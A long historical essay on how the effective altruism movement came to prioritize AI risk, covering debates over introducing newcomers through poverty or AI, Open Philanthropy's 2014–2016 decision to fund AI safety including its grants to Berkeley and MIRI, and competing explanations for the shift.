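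Whether an introduction is deceptive depends partly on what the speaker believes. Alexander often defended concern about AI but said he didn't know whether people should donate to AI charities, so he could recommend bednets sincerely. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan objected to speakers who thought AI was more important but named the Against Malaria Foundation because they expected AI to put people off. Brennan complained that people who donated only to MIRI had written introductions full of examples about poverty, and advised effective altruists to name whichever cause they thought best rather than "get complicated" or "get clever".

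This is a good rule for someone recommending a charity, but it is harder to apply when introducing a whole movement. If every speaker followed it, what newcomers heard would depend on which speaker they met. A speaker can also use poverty as an example, as long as they say they aren't claiming it is the best cause.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, offered a reason besides honesty to mention AI early. He argued in 2016 that a young movement might gain more from attracting people who could examine strange ideas seriously than from attracting people who liked the case for bednets. A small field that needed researchers would gain little from thousands of casual donors. Bensinger still doubted that AI was the best cause to present to the public, and suggested topics stranger than malaria nets but less strange than AI, such as biosecurity and macroeconomic policy.

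He also asked what counted as public, and whether people should discuss only parasitic worms and cash transfers in the movement's Facebook group, which had 9,158 members. Any plan to keep quiet about AI faced the same difficulty, because members discussed their strategy on forums that anyone could read, and in 2015 they let journalists into their conference.

### Introducing a method instead of a cause

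Some effective altruists tried to avoid the choice by defining their movement as the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has. This definition is accurate, and people with very different priorities can accept it. But a newcomer learns almost nothing from it until the speaker gives examples. If the examples are all about malaria and blindness, the newcomer will reasonably conclude that the movement is about global health.

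In *Why long-run focused effective altruism is more common sense* (November 2014), Todd proposed a different set of examples. He thought it was strange to try to do the most good and end up giving cash to Kenyan farmers. Most people who try to improve the world also care about technology, economic growth and better government, because these will help people in the future. He argued that concern for the long run sounded odd only when someone added that reducing existential risk was the best way to help and that AI was the greatest risk. Because people associated the long run with those two claims, speakers often played it down with newcomers.

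Todd suggested telling newcomers, especially those already trying to make a difference, that effective altruists look for causes that are important, tractable and neglected. Speakers could then mention global health, global catastrophic risks, scientific research and prison reform as examples.

The replies were mixed. One person who often talked to academics already used this approach and found that they responded better to it. Shulman agreed that some of the resulting projects would be popular, but he gave the less flattering explanation that many people care most about their own communities. Scientific research and nuclear disarmament visibly help people in rich countries, while bednets help strangers far away.

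Other readers asked what a newcomer should do next. One wanted to know who could make an economy grow, and what a "better" global institution was. Another had asked several supporters of long-run causes how they would spend $1,000 if not on bednets, and had never heard an impressive answer. Todd's introduction might therefore win agreement without producing donations. One suggestion was to present the best bednet charity as a minimum, so that newcomers would know they can do at least this much good and may find something better.

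Todd's proposal also only partly answered the bait-and-switch charge. His list included catastrophic risks, so newcomers would be less surprised to hear about them later. But AI was not among his examples, and someone who joined because of prison reform could still feel misled at a meeting about superintelligence.

In 2019 EA Hub, a website for local groups, told organisers that better-known causes such as poverty and animal welfare were easier to discuss. But it warned that newcomers who had heard only about those causes might see a meeting about something more speculative as a "bait and switch", and it advised organisers to mention AI as well.

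### How an introduction can change the movement

How a movement introduces itself may affect its priorities as well as its reputation, because the people it attracts later run groups, write websites and choose what to tell the next newcomers. An organiser who joined out of concern about AI will probably mention it sooner than one who joined to fight malaria.

Introducing newcomers to the movement through global poverty attracted people who cared about poverty, which by itself should have kept the movement focused on it. These introductions could lead to more work on AI only if newcomers changed their minds, or if those who prioritized poverty left more often or had less influence. Some people did change their minds. One member wrote in 2013 that he had begun with global poverty and come to see existential risk as overwhelmingly important after joining. Another, who took several years to make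 the same change, said in 2022 that he had never felt duped.

The 2017 survey found that new members usually put poverty first, and its report said that causes like AI seemed more appealing "with time and further exposure". But a survey taken at one time can show this pattern even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 people who prioritize poverty and 20 who prioritize AI join a group. If half of the 80 leave within three years and all of the 20 stay, the share prioritizing AI rises from 20% to about 33%.

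| | Prefer poverty | Prefer AI | Share who prefer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they join | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Three years later | 40 | 20 | 33% |

If skeptics of the emphasis on AI left, a survey would find more support for AI among longer-standing members even if none of them had changed their minds. To distinguish departures from changes of mind, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find out why some left. Gleiberman reports that many of those who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away after 2018, which suggests that departures played some part, though nobody has shown how large a part.

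The Centre for Effective Altruism also made deliberate choices about whom to attract. In 2017, Kerry Vaughan, who worked there, compared spreading the movement's ideas through the mass media to a game of Telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. He was tired of hearing that effective altruists cared only about charities backed by randomised trials, and preferred to reach fewer people through conversation. In 2018, the centre described recruitment as a funnel, from people who had heard of the movement down to a small core who worked for it. It said it was concentrating on the last step, turning contributors into core members.

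This is good evidence that the centre selected people on purpose, but its plans for 2018 can't show what its staff intended in 2012, when the movement's introductions were mostly about poverty. In 2015, members disagreed about which way the movement was changing. A reader told Alexander that if early introductions had played down AI and later ones mentioned it more, people would naturally see a takeover. Alexander guessed that the share of members concerned with AI had fallen since 2010, when many members came from Less Wrong, but he admitted that he couldn't check because he had only one year of survey data.

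By 2017, MacAskill was encouraging members to be less cautious about their unusual interests. Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017) describes polished talks about malaria and vegetarian food and, nearby, conversations about the suffering of insects and subatomic particles. In his closing speech, MacAskill urged everyone to "keep EA weird" and showed them a picture of Yudkowsky.

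### The 2018 Handbook and 80,000 Hours

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism published a new edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a collection of essays introducing the movement. Readers complained that it gave far more space to AI and the long-term future than to poverty or animals. Around the same time, members accused the centre, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can of deciding the movement's priorities without regard to what ordinary members thought.

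The Handbook's critics wanted the opposite of what Brennan and Kulveit had asked for. People complained that introductions emphasizing poverty hid what the leaders believed, and that the Handbook, which emphasized the long-term future, ignored what many members believed. A fair introduction could have included both, for example by giving survey results alongside the editors' opinions.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, while keeping its existing advice on other subjects online. Its main reason was that AGI might arrive by 2030, leaving little time for people to change careers and do useful work. The change also made its introduction more honest in the way Brennan wanted, because readers could see straight away what the staff considered most important.

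Critics of the decision worried that it would put off people who were not yet interested in AI. Students who wanted to do good but had no particular cause had long gone to 80,000 Hours for advice, and some had found the rest of the movement through it. If similar students now saw a site about AGI, they might leave before learning how to compare causes. A former researcher at Giving What We Can, who had been sceptical of the change, wrote in 2026 that fast progress in AI had persuaded them that they had been wrong about much of this.

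## How Open Philanthropy came to fund work on AI risk

While members argued about how to introduce AI risk to newcomers, Karnofsky was deciding whether to fund work on it. He had started GiveWell Labs in 2011 to look beyond proven charities. It advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. In 2016 it made AI risk a priority and gave $500,000 to MIRI, which Karnofsky had argued against funding in 2012.

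### The conversation of January 2014

On 16 January 2014, Karnofsky met two of MIRI's leaders. The transcript is titled *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Yudkowsky had found almost nothing by Karnofsky on existential risk, partly because Karnofsky wrote about global catastrophic risks instead. About half of GiveWell Labs' short investigations were about those risks.

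Karnofsky saw no need for a sharp line between extinction and lesser catastrophes. He drew a curve of living standards and human control over nature that stayed flat for most of history and then rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He argued that nobody really knows why it rose, so a disaster that interrupted the rise might end it for good, even if most people survived. He also drew a pie chart for bioterrorism and for climate change in which extinction was a thin slice and lesser catastrophes filled the rest.

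Yudkowsky accepted the charts for those two risks. But he pointed out that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ruining the future is, by his standards, 90 times as bad as an equally likely disaster with a 1% chance of doing so. He also expected the future to depend on events unlike anything happening now, such as an AI improving itself, so he thought continued economic growth would not be enough.

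Karnofsky agreed that AGI would probably be one of the big jumps ahead, but he thought it "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". He also had little faith in long-range plans. He thought people who tried to picture where history was going had a terrible record, while people who simply did good had an excellent one. He argued that growth had made people richer and freer to work on odd problems, citing MIRI and GiveWell as examples. He compared growth to a giant wave that everyone should help to push, and said MIRI was worried about one fish in it.

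Muehlhauser replied that growth might speed up work on AGI more than work on its safety, because many people can work on AGI at the same time, while the theory needed to make it safe has to be developed one step after another. Karnofsky answered that if more people work on protection than on destruction, faster progress gives the destructive ones less time to get lucky. He conceded that it would make sense for someone who knew of a particular danger, and had a plan for it, to want everyone else to slow down.

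Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed less about funding. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. "Less than Good Ventures has," Karnofsky said, adding that existential risks were a great opportunity with not nearly enough funding. Yudkowsky did not want GiveWell to put everything into AI. He guessed that AI research could absorb perhaps $10 million a year before extra money did more good elsewhere.

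They also disagreed about how much a vast future is worth. Karnofsky compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He badly wanted the dirt cleaned off, but thought that making the painting larger might add value only up to a point. He suggested that a happy civilisation of any enormous size might be worth three times as much as a happy one of seven billion people. When he was torn between two views of the world, he gave them roughly equal weight instead of following the one that produced the larger number. He never said that he funded AI work because he had changed his mind about this, so Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives does not explain his decision.

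Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether their different expectations about how AI would turn out explained their whole disagreement. Karnofsky thought it was possible.

### The first report and the first grant

GiveWell Labs began looking into AI that same month with a "shallow" investigation. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that staff usually spent a fixed time on such investigations and checked their findings less thoroughly than they would for a charity recommendation. In June 2014 Karnofsky said he wanted to find out why few people were working on the risk. Experts might have good reasons to think action unnecessary, but he guessed that nobody had got round to it.

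His staff then paused the investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. Open Philanthropy's report that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called it plausible that people would develop systems this century that could do many or even all human mental tasks.

By then Karnofsky believed the danger was real, but he now questioned whether the cause was still neglected. Musk had just given $10 million, and thousands of people were signing the open letter. Whatever had convinced Karnofsky might have convinced other donors too.

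The Future of Life Institute's grant competition gave him a way to check. Open Philanthropy's staff helped with the logistics, and Dario Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy waited to see the applications before committing any money. In late June its staff attended the panel's final meeting and settled on $1,186,000, because that would let the competition fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

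So there were more good proposals than the competition's budget could cover. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the Institute was keeping $4 million of Musk's gift for later and could in principle have spent some of it at once. The effect of Open Philanthropy's money may have been to leave more for the next round. By the time of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the winning teams had published scores of papers, but that count does not show whether the papers made AI safer.

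### One chance in ten within 20 years

On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky published two posts announcing that AI would be a major priority that year. The first, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system that was good only at science could qualify if it sped up research enough.

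He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, that is by 2036, at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least that figure, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He based this on three kinds of evidence:

- **Surveys.** Among the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave this little weight because he thought most of them had answered off the top of their heads.
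- **Recent progress.** In a yearly contest to recognise images, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, while a trained person got 5.1% wrong. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Deep learning had contributed to both, which suggested that a few general methods might go a long way.
- **A list of unsolved problems.** Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, later joined by three other young researchers, listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still could not do. The list was not clearly very long, and no item on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, their own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

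Karnofsky relied most on the third, which readers could not check. The group had not published its list, and he wrote that he did not expect to convince outsiders, who would have to become experts or find advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his.

Karnofsky also explained why this was not a Pascal's mugging. He had always objected to people who went from "I can't prove the probability is low" to "it must be reasonably high". This time he had investigated, and he named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. He thought he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% one in this case. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

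The second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, applied the usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, for example by a dictator, or by accident, if a capable system pursued a badly specified goal. Karnofsky tentatively thought that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions, but that the stakes could still make the risk very important. Few groups worked on either danger, and the largest private donor, Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

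Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and he had learned from talks with researchers about specific problems to work on, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal. Even if the first projects failed, they would help train people who could work on the problem later. He judged that there was "a reasonable amount of potential", and that this was enough given how important and neglected the problem was.

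Besides Karnofsky's 10% figure, a donor needs to estimate how dangerous the AI would be and how much research would reduce the danger. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter, that it then has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a research programme removes a hundredth of that danger. The last two numbers are invented for the example. Together, the three numbers imply a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving all seven billion people alive, or 350,000 lives in expectation. Bednets saved a life for $3,400, by MacAskill's 2015 figure, so the programme would be the better choice if it cost less than about $1.2 billion. If it removed only a hundred-thousandth of the danger, it would save 350 lives in expectation and would have to cost less than about $1.2 million. Karnofsky had studied the chance of transformative AI for a year and had a loose impression of how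 likely it was to kill everyone, but he offered no estimate of how much research would reduce the danger.

At first the commitment was mostly senior staff time, because he knew of few projects that were ready for a grant. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI.

### The grants to Berkeley and MIRI

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of 2016, about $5.5 million over five years, went to the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell was starting the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In May, Karnofsky had written that he wanted top AI researchers to take the lead on safety but that their field gave them little incentive to do so. Russell was the best-known researcher who already wanted to. By September, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* had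 reported that AI risk was now close to the top of Open Philanthropy's priorities.

MIRI was much harder to evaluate. At Open Philanthropy's request, it chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, mostly by newer staff. Four were about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and the fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

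Open Philanthropy summed up MIRI's work as comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Reviewers found most of it technically nontrivial but unremarkable. The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof software that reasons about its own logic, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The same reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built a tool to check proofs inside the system, which a self-modifying program would seem to need. The reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward, and MIRI agreed with that description in comments that Open Philanthropy published. Open Philanthropy also published most of the reviews of the finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*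 (2016).

The advisers' doubts about relevance were more serious. They generally did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky had come to see AI as urgent because of that same possibility.

MIRI's staff had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the research had made progress. If they were right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research, but outsiders also have almost no way to tell good work of this kind from bad, as Kaufman had complained the year before.

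Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for not refusing outright:

- Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about it.
- MIRI had described the problem of giving an AI the right goals in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was doing so. The advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for this.
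- It would add to the number and variety of safety researchers, mostly without taking them away from places where they might do more good.
- It had just begun a second line of research closer to ordinary machine learning.
- Its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review.

Only some of these are reasons to expect good research. The second and last are closer to reasons to reward MIRI for past services. The staff said they had picked a sum to signal how they felt about MIRI, and they could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more reluctant to work on AI safety.

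MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as the largest it had received to date. The next year, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, which was two and a half times as much per year.

### What Karnofsky took back

Karnofsky explained his change of mind on the day MIRI announced its grant, in a blog post called "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About" and a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The three issues were AI risk, the people in effective altruism, and how much a project needs feedback to succeed.

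The main view he retracted was about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has a community of qualified people, and that if they did not endorse MIRI's arguments, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to write down. His best guess was that their objection was his own distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking silly, without concrete reasons to dismiss it.

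The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was then something like a test for Karnofsky. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought it made much the same case as MIRI but more clearly, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. He saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. The reports he heard from Puerto Rico settled the matter for him, although he did not take the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risk than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

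The lack of objections is stronger evidence if experts had looked hard for them. Suppose you start out 70% sure that a strong counterargument exists. If researchers who had one would have had an 80% chance of publishing it by 2015, hearing nothing should lower your confidence to about 32%. If that chance was only 30%, because they were busy and had never given the subject much thought, your confidence should fall only to about 62%. Karnofsky believed that most researchers had not thought much about the subject, so their silence was weaker evidence than he seems to have assumed. His failed prediction about the book's reception is better evidence, since it could easily have come true.

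He partly retracted the technical argument as well. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had expected people to be able to see how an AI reached its advice, but deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect. He still thought tools might work, but was less hopeful. He also acknowledged that MIRI had become better run and more focused.

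The third change was the most general. In 2007 he had believed that useful ideas come almost entirely from trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. GiveWell Labs then looked at 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, many of which had gone much as planned with little feedback along the way. He was impressed by Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which pursued distant goals with little competition or accountability. He also noted that Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple principles to equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, when many people found such views repugnant.

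These examples are a biased sample, since people remember Bentham and Bell Labs because they succeeded. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by checking what famous scientists had believed outside the fields that made them famous, and he found fewer blunders than he expected. His check helps a little, but it doesn't measure how often clever people with a simple argument and no feedback are wrong.

### How much of the 2011 standard survived

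In 2011 Karnofsky had told donors to distrust a rough estimate until they had examined it from many angles. He still held this view in 2016. He thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it was logical and had no obvious flaw, and he wrote that he was as unwilling as ever to back ideas he had not investigated. He thought his work on timelines met this standard. He claimed much less for the rest, and listed among his reservations the possibility that the whole effort was futile.

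Karnofsky dropped the demand for results that outsiders could judge and replaced it with "hits-based giving", the title of a post he had published that April. A funder who gives this way accepts that many grants will fail in the hope that a few will succeed enormously. This approach relies on the funder's judgement, and Karnofsky's depended on private conversations. GiveWell had become known for showing donors its evidence, but on AI risk he was asking them to trust his judgement.

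In his own 2011 model, extra rough estimates strengthen a case only if they are independent. The six researchers who wrote the list of unsolved problems had discussed it with one another for months, so they may have shared the same mistakes. If so, their agreement was only slightly stronger evidence than one researcher's opinion.

Karnofsky described three of the six, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, as "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". He said they were not a representative sample, but argued that it would still be foolish to ignore people at the front of their field who were willing to discuss the question at such length. He wrote in the second post that he might be in an "echo chamber".

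To guard against this, his team asked 35 researchers whom they did not know well for a conversation, especially seeking sceptics. They held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at company laboratories. Most of these researchers were broadly supportive, though few had spent much time on the subject, and only a couple were highly sceptical. The team may still have missed the people best placed to change his mind because, according to Karnofsky, a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

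Karnofsky disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, the main investigator for the MIRI grant. Beckstead had argued with him about existential risk on GiveWell's blog in 2010 and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky thought changes in his social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. One donor who read the disclosures on the MIRI grant complained that analysts should not live with the people they assess or date their colleagues.

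Friendship probably did not decide the MIRI grant, since it would likely have brought more money and kinder reviews. The advisers' ties may even have worked against MIRI. All four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out that June and set out a rival research programme, so they had already decided that a different kind of work was more promising. Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, which was one reason for choosing papers by newer staff. Friendship better explains which arguments Karnofsky heard. He had spent years talking with clever people who worried about AI, but not with anyone who had an equally developed case against worrying.

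### GiveWell and the separation

GiveWell, however, continued to recommend charities that distributed bednets, treated children for worms or gave cash to poor households, and it kept asking for trials and cost-effectiveness estimates. For several years one organisation, with the same two founders, did both this work and the work on AI, and GiveWell's website hosted a version of the AI report.

Karnofsky did not see this as a contradiction, because the two projects served different donors. He said in 2014 that GiveWell had started with charities that had plenty of data because a new group could say something useful about them and the public could follow its reasoning. At GiveWell Labs, his job was to know about many causes for a philanthropist who could afford to support several at once. In 2016 he still thought people with little time to investigate could very reasonably choose GiveWell's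 top charities over more speculative work. He rejected the claim that giving to those charities was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations.

In June 2017 Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation. Karnofsky went with it, and Elie Hassenfeld stayed to run GiveWell.

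## Competing explanations of why AI risk gained priority

By 2017, Open Philanthropy and many of the movement's best-known members had made AI risk a priority, though effective altruists never voted to put it first. GiveWell was directing far more money to the global poor at the time. Whether AI risk had come to dominate the movement depends on whether you look at discussion, opinion, career advice or funding.

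### Attention, opinion, advice and money

AI dominated conversation within effective altruism before it became a priority in career advice. At the August 2015 conference in California, Dylan Matthews found most people talking about AI, although only one of about 30 events was explicitly about it. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list since 2016.

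Ordinary members moved toward AI risk more slowly. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health and poverty dominated the movement's early surveys. AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the surveys first included them. About 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 survey, and *EA Survey cause prioritization* reports that they rated global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological attacks) above the rest, so AI risk had joined poverty among the top-rated causes without replacing it. Respondents could rate several causes highly, and in 2024 at least half of them thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources.

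The most committed members give AI risk higher priority than other members do. Moss and Schmiess analysed one of the surveys and found that people who said they were more engaged were more supportive of longtermist causes, which are chiefly intended to benefit people in the far future.

Global health received more effective altruist funding than AI risk for years. In the summer of 2015, Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to AI research and $25 million to GiveDirectly. Its 2016 grants to Berkeley and MIRI came to about $6 million, most of it spread over five years. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2016 to 2023 at more than $270 million, or about $34 million a year. GiveWell said it had directed more than $140 million to charities in 2018, about four times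 that annual average.

The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because GiveWell's includes gifts from many donors and Open Philanthropy's covers only its own grants. The breakdown of the $270 million also looks wrong, because it assigns $211 million to the Berkeley centre, which started with $5.5 million. But even a large error would not put AI ahead of global health in 2018.

### The order of events

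An explanation of the change has to fit these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Toby Ord meets Nick Bostrom and learns about existential risk |
| 2012 | William MacAskill writes that people who take existential risk seriously will find poverty relief "dwarfed" |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | AI researchers sign the open letter |
| July 2015 | Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, as part of the Future of Life Institute's competition |
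| August 2015 | AI dominates conversation at the California conference |
| March 2016 | The program AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority |

### Founders who already cared

Many journalists and academics say that effective altruism started out buying bednets, then discovered Bostrom's ideas, attracted Silicon Valley's money and drifted toward AI. Gleiberman disputes this. She found that several founders had been interested in existential risk for years before the movement had a name.

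Ord has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met. The two were working together by 2004, and Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he came up with Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create its first logo. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with showing him how to compare charities using public health statistics, was arguing in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives. Nick Beckstead co-founded Giving What We Can's first American chapter in 2010. The next year he won a contest at Bostrom's institute with an essay on existential risk, though in interviews from the same period he talked about global poverty.

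These dates are the strongest part of Gleiberman's case, because anyone can check them. Ord, Matheny and Beckstead cared about existential risk before *Superintelligence*, AlphaGo or Open Philanthropy's grants, so none of those can explain their concern.

Gleiberman also infers that leaders had a strategy of using anti-poverty work to win credibility and then leading recruits toward AI. She based this on 4,836 documents, chosen from more than 12,000, and prioritized posts by leaders and core members. She did not interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than on their own forums. Documents can show that Ord worked with Bostrom in 2004, but not why he asked people in 2009 to pledge money to fight poverty, and he may have thought both causes were good. Gleiberman does not doubt that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good. One reader of her paper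 thought the ambiguity was inherent in the idea of doing the most good, which can lead to bednets or to AI depending on a person's other beliefs.

Documents can still correct people's memories. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that he had taken a long time to come around to longtermism, and that helping unknown future people had at first left him cold. His comments from 2012 show that he already ranked existential risk very highly. Both can be true if he changed his mind between 2009 and 2012, but someone who read only the 2022 account would probably guess a later date.

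If some of the founders cared about AI risk all along, something else must explain why it became so prominent around 2015 rather than in 2012 or 2020.

### Whether the arguments persuaded people

Many insiders say that AI risk gained priority because people heard the arguments and found them convincing. One effective altruist wrote in 2026 that longtermism was a good test of the movement's judgement, because the arguments led members to adopt the idea even though it was unpopular. A critic replied that longtermism is a commitment to certain values, so members can't use their agreement with it as evidence that they reason well.

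If the arguments caused the change, people's views should have shifted when they first encountered the arguments or when someone improved them. The timing loosely fits this explanation. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had published most of the case by 2010, five years before AI dominated the EA Global conference. Interest grew after Bostrom made the case more clearly in *Superintelligence* (2014), but the book also made the subject more respectable, so it is hard to tell whether the clearer argument or the added respectability mattered more.

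Taillandier and colleagues interviewed people who worked on AI safety and existential risk, mostly between 2016 and 2021. A graduate student in computer science told them that for a while he hadn't accepted effective altruists' arguments about AI, because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how much it matters that future people exist and live well. A moral argument persuaded him, and he did not mention any new evidence about AI.

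The same arguments were available to AI researchers and development economists, and few of them decided that AI safety deserved more money than malaria. Effective altruists were probably more receptive because they had already accepted some of the premises. Someone who joined to fight poverty had usually agreed that a child in Africa matters as much as a child next door, and was used to choosing causes by calculation. It is then easier to conclude that people born in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now. Gleiberman calls this sequence a "credibility bridge", in which each claim makes the next seem more plausible until people accept conclusions they would have rejected at the start. But a person who takes these steps may be applying a principle consistently. Her documents show that many people took them in this order, but not whether they reasoned well.

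A historian can say that the arguments for prioritizing AI risk persuaded people without judging whether those arguments were correct. To say that AI risk gained priority because its arguments were better, the historian would have to make that judgment, which is still disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for example, challenges leading arguments that AI threatens human survival, and points out that doubts about such speculative threats may make work on problems like poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

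### AlphaGo and progress in AI

AlphaGo's victory can't have started the shift toward AI risk. It came seven months after the conference, and Karnofsky's staff had started looking into AI in January 2014. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority less than two months after the match, and Karnofsky mentioned the match when he explained why, but he relied more on a list of problems that AI still couldn't solve than on recent successes. The match may have made his announcement easier to believe.

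The steadier progress of the preceding years, for example in image recognition, is a more plausible explanation. But most AI researchers, who saw these results first and understood them best, did not take up AI safety. Progress could make powerful AI seem closer, but whether that alarmed people depended on what they already believed about its dangers.

In surveys of effective altruists, ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since the surveys first included it. This pattern fits a long series of AI advances, or gradual persuasion, better than a single famous match such as AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol, although a yearly survey could miss a brief jump.

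Progress in AI explains the changes of the 2020s much more convincingly, including Matthews's retraction and 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AGI. If AI had stalled in 2016, neither Matthews nor 80,000 Hours would have had the same reason to change course.

### Respectability

The timing is consistent with endorsements having helped AI risk gain priority. The op-ed by Hawking and Russell, Bostrom's book and the open letter all appeared in the 15 months before the conference, and Musk, Bostrom and Russell were on its main panel.

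If the endorsements worked by removing a stigma, people who already worried about AI but had kept fairly quiet about it should have changed first. Several of the leaders fit this pattern. Gleiberman dates their more open support for work on AI and existential risk to about 2016 or 2017, although some had held these views for a decade. Bostrom had sought respectability for even longer. In 2004 he described an effort to turn transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, into "a more academically respectable and intellectually serious inquiry".

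The stigma persisted in some places. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might spend more time on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would then stop getting funding and could not support as many students. The field needed money as well as famous supporters to recruit people like him.

### What the money changed

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority nine months after the conference, so its decision can't explain what Matthews saw there. It had made one AI grant the month before the conference, but $1.2 million for university research teams is unlikely to have changed what people there talked about. The decision was partly a result of effective altruism's shift towards AI. Karnofsky had met several of his advisers on AI through effective altruism, and Daniel Dewey, who ran the programme, came from Bostrom's institute.

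Once the grants began, they could change the movement out of proportion to their size. A donor with $1 million can buy 200,000 bednets at $5 each, and nearly all of that money leaves the movement. The same sum spent on AI safety might employ ten people for a year at $100,000 each. Some of them will probably be effective altruists, who post on the movement's forums, speak at its conferences and advise students. Gleiberman writes that effective altruists are the donors in the movement's public version and the recipients in its inner version.

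This may be why engaged members moved toward AI even while global health got more money. If they had simply followed the largest sums, they would have moved toward global health.

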